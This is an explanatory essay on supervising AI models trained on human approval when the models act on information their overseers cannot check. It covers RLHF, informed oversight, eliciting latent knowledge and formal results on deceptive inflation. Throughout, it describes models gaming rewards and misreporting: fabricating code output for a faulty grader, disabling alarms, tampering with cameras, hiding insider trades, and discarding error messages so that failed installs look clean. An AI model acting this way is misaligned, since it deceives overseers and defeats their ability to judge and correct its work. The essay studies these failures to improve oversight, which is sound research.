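# Supervising AI models that act on cues people cannot check

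## What the supervisor sees and what the model acts on

Supervising an AI model means judging its outputs, either to train the model or to check its work before anyone relies on it. The supervisor is a person, or a person with tools, and supervision works as long as that person can tell good outputs from bad ones. This becomes difficult when an output depends on information that the supervisor cannot see or understand. Training on the supervisor's approval can then produce a model whose work looks good but has a flaw that the usual check misses. This matters because language models are commonly trained on human approval, and people now ask these models for code, proofs and medical advice that they could not have written themselves.

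### From ratings to behaviour

The usual way to train on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a program tries things out, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) based that reward on human choices to train programs that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of a second or two each and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds. The researchers trained a second program to predict these choices, and its predictions became the reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a movement that is hard to score with a hand-written rule.

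OpenAI used the method to train a language model to follow general instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model, a network that scores answers, to predict those rankings. Finally, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts and learned from the reward model's scores, with no person rating those answers. RLHF has since become one part of a longer process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between training on example answers and training on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics with a known solution.

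A single rating contains very little information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real pair of answers to the question of who is president of South Africa. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The rater preferred the second answer. The label records only that choice, so it doesn't show whether the rater chose the answer for its correct name or for its length and care. A reward model has to use many other pairs to separate these two explanations, if it can.

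It does so with a standard statistical assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted chance that a person prefers an answer is 50% when both answers score equally, about 73% when it leads by one point, and about 95% when it leads by three. The developer adjusts the reward model so that it gives the highest possible probability to the choices people actually made. The developer then updates the policy, which is the field's word for the model in training. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Liu and colleagues explain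 that without this penalty, the model may drift towards answers that exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

### Approval and quality

The proxy reward, R, is the score used in training, either a rater's approval or a reward model's prediction of it. The true reward, R*, is the score the same output would get from a judge who knew its real quality. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* uses this notation and treats R* as inaccessible. The two scores are nearly the same on matters of taste, such as the tone of a birthday message, but they can differ greatly on matters of fact that the rater may get wrong.

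The reward model may predict the raters' judgements badly, or the raters may judge the outputs badly. More ratings help with the first problem, but in the second case fresh ratings from the same people will confirm the error. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, acknowledges that high marks from the people who supplied its labels show that the model fits their judgement, but not whether their judgement captures what matters. Ouyang and colleagues also asked contractors who had supplied no training data, and these contractors preferred the trained model at about the same rate as those who had. That is decent evidence that the model was not merely fitted to the quirks of a few individuals, but it cannot reveal errors that both groups miss.

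### Errors that average out and errors that a model can learn

Raters often make mistakes, but most do little harm. Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, but one time in five they click the wrong button for reasons unrelated to either answer. A still wins 68% of the recorded comparisons. In general, a slip rate of ε turns a true share p into ε + (1 − 2ε)p, so the better answer stays ahead as long as ε is below one half. Its lead shrinks, so the developer needs more comparisons to be sure of it (about 2.8 times as many in this example). Christiano and colleagues allowed for such slips in their reward predictor by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

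Suppose instead that raters also reward a confident tone. Answer B is better by one point, but A sounds more confident, and raters add a point and a half for that. They will choose A about 62% of the time. Ten thousand more comparisons would only give a more precise estimate of A's apparent half-point lead. The reward model learns to add a point and a half for confidence, and the policy update then makes the model sound confident everywhere, including where it is wrong, because tone is easier to change than content. Flattery can work in the same way, and it led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

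*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies this reasoning to biases caused by raters' condition while they work. Raters who share working conditions can be biased in the same direction on the same class of prompts, and the reward model is then likely to learn that bias. A larger dataset does not reliably help, though the cited evidence for this comes from ordinary supervised learning, not RLHF.

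The cleanest experiments replace the human rater with a program, which lets the experimenter compute R* exactly. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and introduced errors into the program that marked the answers. Moderate random errors slowed learning but made little difference to the final result. Errors tied to a feature of the answer did more harm. In some runs, the marker accepted any answer, right or wrong, that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the front of mostly sound arithmetic, and improvement stalled because nearly every answer earned full reward. When the word was "python", they wrote something that looked like computer code and made up its output. True accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an undamaged marker,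 according to figures in Gupta and Joshi (2026), *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers.

How bad the outcome was depended on how often the model already used the rewarded feature before training, and on whether answers with that feature tended to be better or worse than the rest. The marker's overall error rate predicted the outcome poorly. One marker accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, and another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided marker made fewer errors at the start but produced worse models, especially when training the larger of the two models.

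Wrongly rejecting good answers did less damage than wrongly accepting bad ones. When the grader rejected every answer in English, one model learned to do its maths in Chinese. But Egashira and colleagues also point out that a model has nothing to learn from in a domain where the grader rejects everything. Human raters who mark down whatever they cannot follow would create that situation.

Even random error can lower performance. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, against 76% with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed. All these figures come from automatic checkers with all-or-nothing marks, and human error is more diffuse than a single magic word, so the effect sizes should not be applied to RLHF. The difference between learnable and unlearnable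 errors does apply, and I think it follows from the arithmetic above.

### Three kinds of opaque cue

Raters make systematic errors for many reasons, including haste and vanity. The reason that matters most here is opaque cues, which are information that affects the model's output but that the supervisor cannot observe or does not understand. A cue that is opaque to one supervisor may be clear to another. There is nothing wrong with a model acting on opaque cues, and people often want to use a model because it does.

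**Facts the supervisor never observes.** A homeowner judges a plumber's work after the wall is closed. The tap runs and the tiles are straight, but the joint behind them could be sound or about to leak. The homeowner approves either way, so approval gives the plumber no reason to make a good joint. If a careless joint saves an hour that the plumber then spends on the tiles, approval favours the careless joint. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a similar case in which people judged from flat images whether a simulated robot hand was grasping an object. The hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of towards it, which looked the same to them as grasping.

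A supervisor can observe data without being able to interpret it. A patient looking at her own X-ray sees the whole image but cannot tell whether a faint line is a fracture. More time does not help much. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checked machine-written summaries of passages with no time limit and missed over half of the critical errors. They class missing information as a problem that better practice within RLHF could address, but they class the difficulty of judging hard tasks as fundamental, which means it calls for another method or additional safeguards. That seems right, but how fundamental the limit is depends on whether a better-informed judge exists, such as a radiologist the patient can ask.

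**Statistical regularities with no short justification.** A bank's software blocks a card payment at a petrol station. The hour, the amount, the place and the order of the last twenty purchases each shifted the odds of fraud slightly, and together they pushed the odds past a threshold. The customer can read and understand every one of those purchases on her statement, and none looks suspicious. An expert can't help here as a radiologist can, because there may be no reason short enough to state. The bank can, however, count how many blocked payments turned out to be fraudulent. The case for trusting the cue therefore rests on a track record, which a supervisor who must rate a single decision on its merits doesn't have.

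### A mistaken model and an informed one

Raters can approve the same wrong answer from two models that give it for different reasons. Suppose raters check answers about drug doses against a handbook with an outdated figure. One model gives the outdated figure because its training text contained nothing newer. Another learned the corrected figure from its training text but gives the old one because raters have approved it every time.

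However, newer text would correct only the mistaken model. The informed model already has the information, so the developer must change what earns the reward or find some other way to get the information out. Supervision by someone who knows everything the model knows about whether its action is good is called informed oversight. Greater ability tends to correct plain mistakes, but Anthropic expects the problem with an informed model to start once the model is sophisticated enough to predict the raters' error, R − R*. It compares the model to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher and learns to write answers that get high grades even when the student knows they are flawed. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) likewise cites evidence that more capable agents exploit a badly specified reward more.

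None of this requires an intention to deceive. The policy update makes highly rated answers more likely, even if the model had to set aside information to produce them. The model may not retain that information. In the "python" runs, the models got worse at the arithmetic itself, which Egashira and colleagues describe as unlearning. After training on a flawed reward, a model may still be able to do better or may have lost that ability, and the supervisor cannot tell which from the ratings.

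### "Scalable oversight", then and now

This area of research is usually called "scalable oversight". The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), although the abstract uses "scalable supervision". *Concrete Problems* describes a robot that cleans an office. Its owners want a result that would please them if they spent a few hours inspecting it. They can't do that for every training example, so training has to rely on signals that are quick to check, such as visible dirt, and a robot can satisfy those by hiding the mess under the rug. The paper proposes inspecting thoroughly once in a while and letting the robot learn which quick signals predict the result of a thorough inspection. Hiding the mess improves the owners' first impression but not their verdict after a thorough inspection, so a robot that learned from both would avoid it.

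That remedy assumes that a thorough inspection finds the truth. In the 2016 version of the problem, a supervisor with enough resources can obtain R*. Later usage mostly drops this assumption. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both the original definition, making good use of limited human oversight, and one from 2022, supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for techniques that may let less capable systems oversee more capable ones, for instance by giving the overseer more computing power or by having strong systems debate each other. It cautions that these techniques might not scale to superhuman systems. A thorough inspection does not help an overseer who cannot judge what it reveals. Research on such techniques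 has made progress in limited settings, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using one of these protocols in production.

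## The argument that a supervisor must know what the model knows

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on training simulated robots from human choices, asked what a supervisor needs in order to judge a model's work well. He argued that even a supervisor more intelligent than the model can reward bad work, because the model may know things about its own action that the supervisor doesn't. Closing this gap in knowledge is called the informed oversight problem.

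### A copied painting and unreadable traffic

In Christiano's first example, someone asks a model for an original picture. The model takes an existing picture, changes it a little and submits the result. It needs to have seen only one picture to do this, but to detect the copying, the supervisor would have to compare the result with every picture the model might have copied. Being a better artist than the model is little help, because the quality of the work depends partly on how the model made it, and the picture doesn't show that.

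If the model looks up images while it works, the developer can recover the history from a log of the images it consulted. But the model may have memorised a painting during training. Then there would be no lookup to log, and the developer would need a way to read the memory out of the model's parameters.

The problem remains if the developer replaces ratings with imitation. Suppose the developer trains the model to make pictures that a second program cannot distinguish from an honest artist's. Detecting a copied picture is as hard for that program as it was for the supervisor. The developer can't help the program by showing it how the model made each picture, since this would also reveal which pictures came from the model.

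The stakes are higher in Christiano's other example, where a model defends a computer system and earns a reward when the system's owner sees no sign of an attack. The model can earn that reward by keeping intruders out or by disabling the means of detecting them. Recording every bit that crosses the network would not solve this problem, because a harmless-looking sequence of bits can do a great deal of damage. A supervisor can therefore miss trouble because they never observe the relevant fact, as with the painting's origin, or because they cannot interpret what they observe, as with the network traffic.

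People can make the same mistake without AI. An administrator with an unreliable intrusion detector might try several fixes, find one that only silences the detector, and keep using it. A model makes the mistake more likely because it searches through many more fixes. Suppose one possible fix in a thousand silences the detector without stopping any intruder. An administrator who tries ten fixes at random has about a 1% chance of trying one of these. A program that tries ten thousand will almost certainly try several, and will select them if they score best. The administrator also tends to know why she expected a fix to work, which gives her some protection.

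### How much the supervisor has to know

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a reference site, gives the problem a more formal statement. A strong agent supervises a weaker one and rewards each output it produces. The reward must be an efficient estimate of the output's true value relative to the weaker agent, which roughly means that nothing the weaker agent knows lets it predict the supervisor's error. With R for the reward and R* for the true value, one way to write this is:

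E[R*(y) − R(y) | everything the model knows] = 0, for every output y it could choose

Here E is the average the model should expect, given its information. If the condition holds, the output with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected value. The supervisor may still be wrong often, as long as the model cannot predict in which direction. Suppose the model defending the network expects a software patch to receive a reward of 0.7 and have a value of 0.7, while disabling the alarms would receive 0.95 and have a value of 0.1. The model can predict that the supervisor will overrate disabling the alarms by 0.85, so the reward favours the wrong action. A supervisor who knew about the alarms would give that action a reward of 0.1, and the patch would then have the higher reward.

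A supervisor can be generally intelligent and still not know what the model knows. In one of Arbital's examples, the model solves a Sudoku and submits some of the digits, which are valuable if they belong to any complete solution. The supervisor can solve the puzzle too, but it may find a different solution and be unable to tell whether the model's digits belong to one. In another example, the supervisor wants cat pictures that contain no hidden messages. It cannot detect such messages, so it has to give the same score to a picture with a hidden message as to one without.

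A version with one-way functions makes the difference between these cases clearer. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to run it backwards. If the supervisor wants a string made from an input that begins with 111, the model can reveal the input, and the supervisor can quickly recompute the string. If the supervisor instead wants a string that does *not* come from any short input of this form, a model that chose its string at random has no short proof that it complied. A model that cheated could prove that it did by revealing the input it used, but it has an incentive to hide it. A comment on the entry notes that good work has a short proof in the Sudoku case, while only bad work has one in the case of hidden messages. Realistic tasks involve many arguments on both sides, so the supervisor must also elicit the unfavourable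 ones.

Informed oversight may still require less than a full understanding of the model. One worry is that the supervisor would have to reverse-engineer everything the model does, which would make training about as laborious as writing the program by hand. Christiano's counterexample is linear regression, the standard method for fitting a straight-line formula to data, such as house prices against floor area. He thinks a regression probably knows nothing its user doesn't, even though running one is much easier than working out the formula by hand. The supervisor needs to know the facts a model has learned, which is easier than following every step of its computation. It is unclear how much easier this is for a large neural network, since such a network can learn regularities that no person has looked for.

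### Refusing what one does not understand

In a forum discussion of the problem, a reader suggested that the supervisor could give a low rating to any action whose rationale it can't follow. This would hold the model to the supervisor's level, but the developer might raise that level later, for instance by letting the supervisor consult many copies of an existing model.

A supervisor that approves only actions it understands loses those that work for reasons it can't see. Christiano described the choice on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that people can't follow. They can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or they can refuse and permanently give up "some large space of possible things your AI could do". A stronger supervisor might eventually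 follow the argument, but by then a stronger model would be proposing actions for even more obscure reasons. Developers who gave up such actions would also have to compete with others who didn't.

Understanding an action is also hard to define. Every action has some consequences that the supervisor understands and others that it doesn't. A reviewer can follow every line of a short program and not notice that one of them lets an attacker in. She would sincerely report that she understood the code, and the rule would allow it.

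The reader then offered a softer rule, under which the supervisor asks how much it would approve of the action if it had thought of the action itself. People approve their own plans without foreseeing everything, but they usually know why each part is there. A model trained on approval may have picked its plan because of how it would look to the supervisor, so that plan can warrant more suspicion than an identical one the supervisor made itself.

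### Asking for an explanation

The model could instead submit its reasons along with the action. This works well for the Sudoku, where the supervisor can check the action against the rest of the solution, but badly when an honest explanation would lower the rating.

Christiano had raised the possibility of rewarding the model with the supervisor's rating plus a bonus for how informative its explanation is. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, pointed out that this goes wrong when a good explanation lowers the rating. Suppose a polished copy earns 9 points if the model doesn't disclose the copying and 3 if it does, while an original picture earns 8 and has nothing to disclose. A bonus of 4 for disclosure raises the 3 to 7, so the model copies and doesn't disclose it. A bonus of 8 raises it to 11, so the model copies and discloses it. The original picture is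 never the best choice, whatever the bonus, because an undisclosed copy always earns more. According to the comment on Arbital's entry, a model that picks both the action and the explanation will similarly favour actions that give it a lot to explain.

Saunders's alternative, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, starts with any check that catches forbidden actions at least sometimes. It sets the penalty in inverse proportion to the chance of being caught, a principle the post takes from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's work on punishment. If ordinary rewards run from 0 to 1 and the check catches one forbidden action in a thousand, a penalty of 1,000 is enough. An action the model knows is forbidden then has an expected reward of at most 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1,000 = −0.001.

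The arithmetic is correct, but a model could have difficulty learning from such a rare penalty. If the check catches one forbidden action in a million, the model will on average take a million of them before it receives the penalty. And if the check in the first example also falsely flagged one honest action in a thousand, honest work would carry the same expected penalty as cheating.

Some of what a model learns from its training data is also hard to explain, like the many slight signs of fraud behind the bank's blocked payment. The reader in the forum discussion asked whether access to the training data would let the supervisor know as much as the model. It should help, and it is one reason to think the problem isn't hopeless. But training adjusts the model's parameters over an enormous number of examples, and nobody has shown that a person looking through the same examples would learn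 everything the model did.

A model's explanation of its own answer also leaves out whatever the model has an incentive to leave out. Debate is meant to address this by having a second model try to expose the flaws in the first one's answer.

### Accepting what has worked

A supervisor who can't follow the reasons can still look at results. People took aspirin for decades before anyone explained how it works, and a supervisor who refused all evidence of this kind would give up a lot. But the results may only look good, for example when no alarm sounds because the alarms are off.

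The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was famous for stating theorems without proof. Suppose his colleagues check a thousand of his claims and find every one correct. They now have good reason to trust his intuition on similar claims that they could check. But suppose his intuition also suggests claims they have no way to check. It might be reliable in general, or only where they can check it. Both hypotheses predict a perfect record on the thousand claims, so by Bayes' rule that record doesn't change the odds between them. Colleagues who thought general reliability was four times as likely before the checks should still think so afterwards.

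Those odds may be good enough for one decision, but they are poor for a long chain of decisions. If a conclusion rests on ten independent sources, each with an 80% chance of being generally reliable, the chance that all ten are reliable is about 11%.

A source that is right only where people check it may be unreliable elsewhere without being dangerous. The danger is serious when a source has its own aim and gives true answers to earn trust that it will later exploit. Its outputs contain no sign of this while it is earning that trust, so the supervisor would have to know what is going on inside it.

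*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes the argument more concrete. A developer trains a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then searches for actions whose predicted pictures look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. A long run of good pictures cannot rule this out. The model may still represent the tampering internally, even though the predicted pictures don't show it. The paper calls this latent knowledge, and the supervisor needs some way to get at it.

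### DeepMind's target for feedback

Google DeepMind has since built informed oversight into its safety plans, and so had to say what it means for an AI system to know something. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) treats a harmful output as misaligned if the system produced it for intrinsic reasons that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training process.

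A reason can be intrinsic even if the system can't state it. Suppose a model that assesses loans marks down applicants from a minority group but can't report doing so. The applicant's group still counts as an intrinsic reason if a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, can detect it. Shah and colleagues compare this to an unconscious bias, which affects what a person does even though they can't describe it.

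Including the training process matters because training can exploit a supervisor's error even if the model never represents it as an error. In one of their scenarios, training rewards a trading system for making money and penalizes it when someone catches it trading on inside information. This may produce a system that "honestly believes" its trades were legitimate, perhaps because it has forgotten the fraudulent ones. If questioned, the system would sincerely deny the fraud, but the evidence is in the rewards, which reinforced fraud that went undetected.

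With this definition, the principle of informed oversight is that a system would not be misaligned if its supervisor knew everything the system knew when it produced an output and always endorsed outputs correctly. If the system knows that a plan has harmful side effects, the supervisor can ask for the main ones. The system will either describe them or decide to conceal them. A fully informed supervisor would know about a decision to conceal them, because the system knows about it.

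Amplified oversight, DeepMind's term for research towards this goal, has the more modest aim of judging one input and output at a time. Feedback on a superhuman system's output should be as good as what a person could give if they understood all of the system's reasons for it and could reflect without limit on the right decision.

A person could meet one of these conditions without the other. A rater who knows all the reasons behind two proposals may still prefer the longer one out of habit. Shah and colleagues list many such biases, including a preference for answers that match one's own views. Unlimited reflection is supposed to remove these biases, but it can't reveal which picture an artist copied if the evidence isn't in the painting.

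Nobody can collect feedback from this ideal person, so researchers have to create smaller gaps in knowledge or ability. They may hide a text from the judge and show it to the model, or use a weaker model as the judge. Shah and colleagues point out that hiding a text clearly represents an intrinsic reason that the supervisor lacks, but doesn't weaken the judge's reasoning. Future systems may also reason and persuade better than the people judging them. Using a weaker model as the judge captures more of that difference, but the weaker model may reason too poorly to give a useful training signal.

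Ideal feedback would correct a reward that favours the wrong outputs, but a model can still learn an unintended goal that fits all of its training feedback and then act on that goal in a new situation. DeepMind deals with this second problem separately.

### Reasons without a short justification

Most proposals for amplified oversight rely on AI systems to explain or argue for what they do. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that some inferences have no succinct justification. Such inferences may rest on statistical correlations in a large dataset, or on concepts that a system can learn from experience but that have no short description in words. The paper describes AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, as having an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any person's. A biologist can compare a predicted structure with a measured one, but the comparison doesn't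 explain why AlphaFold made that prediction.

These are intrinsic reasons too, and Shah and colleagues want oversight methods to take them into account even when nobody can make them explicit. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the person understand all the reasons. If a decision rests on ten thousand slight correlations, a complete list of them is no more useful to a person than the raw data. A more workable standard might be whether a person would have reached the same conclusion after learning properly from that data. Learning the prior, which trains a model to generalise from data as a person would, is an attempt to meet such a standard.

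*Towards formalizing universality*, a later post by Christiano, tries to make the requirement precise. It defines ascription universality, which is meant to capture the idea that a question-answering system is better informed than any particular simpler computation. A supervisor built on such a system would know what the simpler model knows. Christiano starts by asking whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is fundamentally beyond human understanding. If such reasoning exists, a supervisor who relies on human understanding alone again faces the choice Christiano described about the accelerator. Shah and colleagues consider informed oversight tractable in principle, because misalignment is a property of the model itself, but they don't know whether it will be effective in practice.

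### Harms the system did not foresee

A supervisor who knows only what the model knows will miss whatever the model has missed. Suppose someone asks an AI system to design a new compound, and the compound turns out to be destructive in a way the system did not anticipate. Shah and colleagues compare this to ice-nine, the fictional substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. The harm comes from a fact about the outside world, so knowing all of the system's reasons would not have revealed it. A smaller example is a system that tells a joke about death without knowing that the listener is at a funeral.

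DeepMind classifies these cases as mistakes and proposes ordinary safety engineering for them. A developer can make the system more capable, keep it out of extremely high-stakes settings, or deploy it in stages. The developer can also put a separate safety check between the system and the world, as Google did with an AI system that controlled data-centre cooling. Shah and colleagues think mistakes are much less likely than misalignment to cause severe harm. Their main exceptions are military uses and research that creates a dangerous technology before anyone recognises the danger.

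The line between a mistake and misalignment depends on what a system can predict "in principle", and the definition does not specify how much thinking this allows. The system that designs the compound may have learned that the compound breaks down in heat, and separately that one of the breakdown products is poisonous, without connecting the two facts. Whether it knew of the danger then depends partly on how we define knowing. In practice, the supervisor could have the system spend more time looking for ways the compound might cause harm, and ask what it found before approving the design.

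## Formal results on training with a mistaken supervisor

A judge who is right most of the time can improve a model for a while and then make it worse, even if the judge does not change. In an invented example, 60% of a model's outputs are correct, 30% are visibly flawed and 10% have a hidden flaw. The judge approves 90% of the correct outputs, 10% of the visibly flawed ones and 95% of those with a hidden flaw. The developer discards the rejected outputs and retrains the model to produce each kind of output as often as it appears among the approved ones. The judge then rates the retrained model's outputs, and the process repeats.

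Out of 1,000 outputs in the first round, the judge approves 540 correct ones, 30 with a visible flaw and 95 with a hidden flaw. Of these 665, 81.2% are correct, up from 60%, but the results differ in later rounds.

| After round | Correct | Visibly flawed | Hidden flaw | Judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 81.2% | 4.5% | 14.3% | 87.1% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 0.5% | 15.6% | 90.4% |
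| 10 | 77.7% | 0.0% | 22.3% | 91.1% |
| 20 | 67.0% | 0.0% | 33.0% | 91.6% |
| 34 | 48.8% | 0.0% | 51.2% | 92.6% |

The first two rounds remove nearly all the visible flaws. After that, each round multiplies the ratio of hidden flaws to correct outputs by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. The ratio starts at one to six, and by round 34 hidden flaws outnumber correct outputs. The share of correct outputs peaks in round two and is below its initial 60% by round 26. Approval rises in every round, so a developer who tracks only approval would think the model was steadily improving.

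The share of correct work declines because the judge approves work with hidden flaws five percentage points more often than correct work. This could happen if cutting a corner leaves more time for polish, as with the plumber who skimps on the joint and lays better tiles. If the judge approved both kinds at 90%, the correct share would level off at about 86%. If it approved correct work at 90% and work with hidden flaws at 85%, the flawed work would slowly disappear.

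The example assumes that approval depends only on the kind of output, that the retrained model reproduces the approved mixture exactly, and that no new kinds of output appear. Its most important assumption is that the judge receives no new information, such as a program crashing a month later or a patient coming back with the same complaint. If an inspector thoroughly examined a random tenth of the approved outputs and discarded any with hidden flaws, 85.5% of outputs with hidden flaws would survive each round, against 90% of correct outputs, so the share with hidden flaws would shrink instead of growing. In this example, inspecting a little over 5% of the approved outputs would be enough to make that share shrink, provided that the inspector can recognise the flaw.

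### From rounds of approval to RLHF

RLHF doesn't usually work by throwing away rejected outputs, but the two procedures are closely related. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied image generators that learn from pictures which users have picked out of earlier generators' output. If users choose from a very large number of candidates, one round changes the probability of an output x from p(x) to

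p(x) · e^(r(x)) / (the average of e^r over all outputs),

where r is the reward that describes the users' taste. In the example above, e^r is the judge's approval rate. After t rounds, the starting probability of each output has a factor of e^(t·r(x)), apart from rescaling. RLHF with a penalty of weight β for drifting from the starting model gives a factor of e^(r(x)/β). So t rounds of selection have the same effect as RLHF with β = 1/t, and a developer who weakens the penalty is in effect running more rounds.

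Ferbach and colleagues proved that the expected reward rises until the model produces only the outputs with the highest reward. Their reward is whatever the users select for, so in the example this guarantees a model that produces only outputs with hidden flaws. A follow-up, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), considers malicious curators and shows that the expected reward may still reach its maximum but can also oscillate below it.

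Mixing in older data limits the drift. In the invented example, if half of each round's training data came from the original model, the mixture would settle at about 71% correct, 16% visibly flawed and 13% with a hidden flaw. Ferbach and colleagues proved in general that such a mix keeps the model within a bounded distance of the reference data while still raising the reward above its starting level. However, many of the visible flaws, which the judge could have removed, also remain.

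A result on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, tells us when a flaw will spread. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed the ideal outcome of RLHF. Let w be the factor that training applies to an output's probability before rescaling, and let g be 1 if the output has the flaw and 0 otherwise. Then

change in the share of flawed outputs = Cov(g, w) / E[w],

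where E is the average over the starting model's outputs and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if flawed outputs tend to have larger factors. In the first round of the example, the average factor is 0.665 and the covariance for hidden flaws is 0.095 − 0.1 × 0.665 = 0.0285. Dividing gives 0.043, which is the rise from 10% to 14.3%.

A flaw therefore spreads if outputs with it get a larger average factor than outputs without it, even if correct outputs get a larger factor still. Hidden flaws become more common in the first round mainly because visibly flawed outputs score so badly. The direction can also reverse as optimisation gets stronger, because stronger optimisation gives more weight to the outputs with the very highest rewards. In the example, the share of correct outputs rises and then falls. This mechanism can't amplify a flaw that the starting model never produces.

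The same reasoning applies to a developer who draws many answers from an unchanged model and uses the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction for sycophancy that subtracts a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with the user. The developer has to recognise agreement to apply this penalty, so the same approach cannot correct flaws that the developer has no way to recognise.

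### A supervisor who sees part of what happened

The selection example takes the judge's approval rates as given. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, derive them from what the evaluator sees and believes. The model observes everything that happens, which we can call s. The evaluator sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B about what might have produced it. She then rates the log by the average true value of those possibilities:

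R(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · R*(s′), summed over every s′ she considers possible.

Lang and colleagues proved that standard RLHF, with unlimited comparisons and a fixed observation for each state, favours the policy with the highest average R. The evaluator in this theory is honest and calculates correctly. She makes random slips that fit the Bradley-Terry model, but these average out with more data.

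In one example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on the graphics chip. The assistant can add a short instruction that discards error messages, so that a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt. Installing only the drivers scores 1 point, and installing CUDA successfully as well scores 11. If the CUDA installation fails and the log shows it, the total is −4, and a hidden failure scores even lower.

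Suppose a hidden failure brings the total to −9, the installation works half the time, and the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a silent log hides a failure. She then values a silent log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1, which is higher than the −4 for a visible error message.

| After installing the drivers, the assistant... | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| tries to install CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
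| tries to install CUDA and discards any error | 1 | 5 |
| stops | 1 | −1 |

RLHF selects the second row. The honest attempt would look better only if the evaluator put the chance of concealment above 50%. In general the threshold is 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra harm from hiding a failure (5 points here). The threshold falls as r grows, so if hiding is very harmful, even slight suspicion is enough to deter it.

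Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for cases where a policy looks better than the best honest policy and the evaluator overestimates it more. The other failure they describe is overjustification, in which the model gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. They compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

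The main theorem is that deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both must occur whenever RLHF prefers a policy that isn't truly optimal and rejects one that is. For any policy, the average of R (the supervisor's estimate) minus the average of R* (the true value) equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Moving from the truly best policy to the one RLHF prefers raises the average of R and lowers the average of R*, so the difference grows. This means that the average overestimate has risen, which is deceptive inflation, or the average underestimate has fallen, which is overjustification, or both.

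A more suspicious evaluator can also reward the wrong behavior. In a second example, the assistant installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log is silent both when the installation succeeds and when the assistant doesn't try. The assistant can also produce a long log that proves success, which the evaluator would rather not read. The chance of success is 90%. A quiet success is worth 6, a success with the long log 5, stopping 1 and a failure 0. If the evaluator thinks a silent log means success half the time, the long log looks best to her, with an expected value of 4.5, although the quiet installation is worth 5.4. If she raises her trust to 80%, stopping looks best, so the assistant does nothing and gets credit for work it hasn't done.

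The assistant learns to give needless proof when the evaluator trusts it too little, and to stay idle when the evaluator trusts it too much. Lang and colleagues trained simulated assistants on both examples with an artificial evaluator. The assistants' behaviour changed where the theory predicted in every case of the first example and in all but four of the second.

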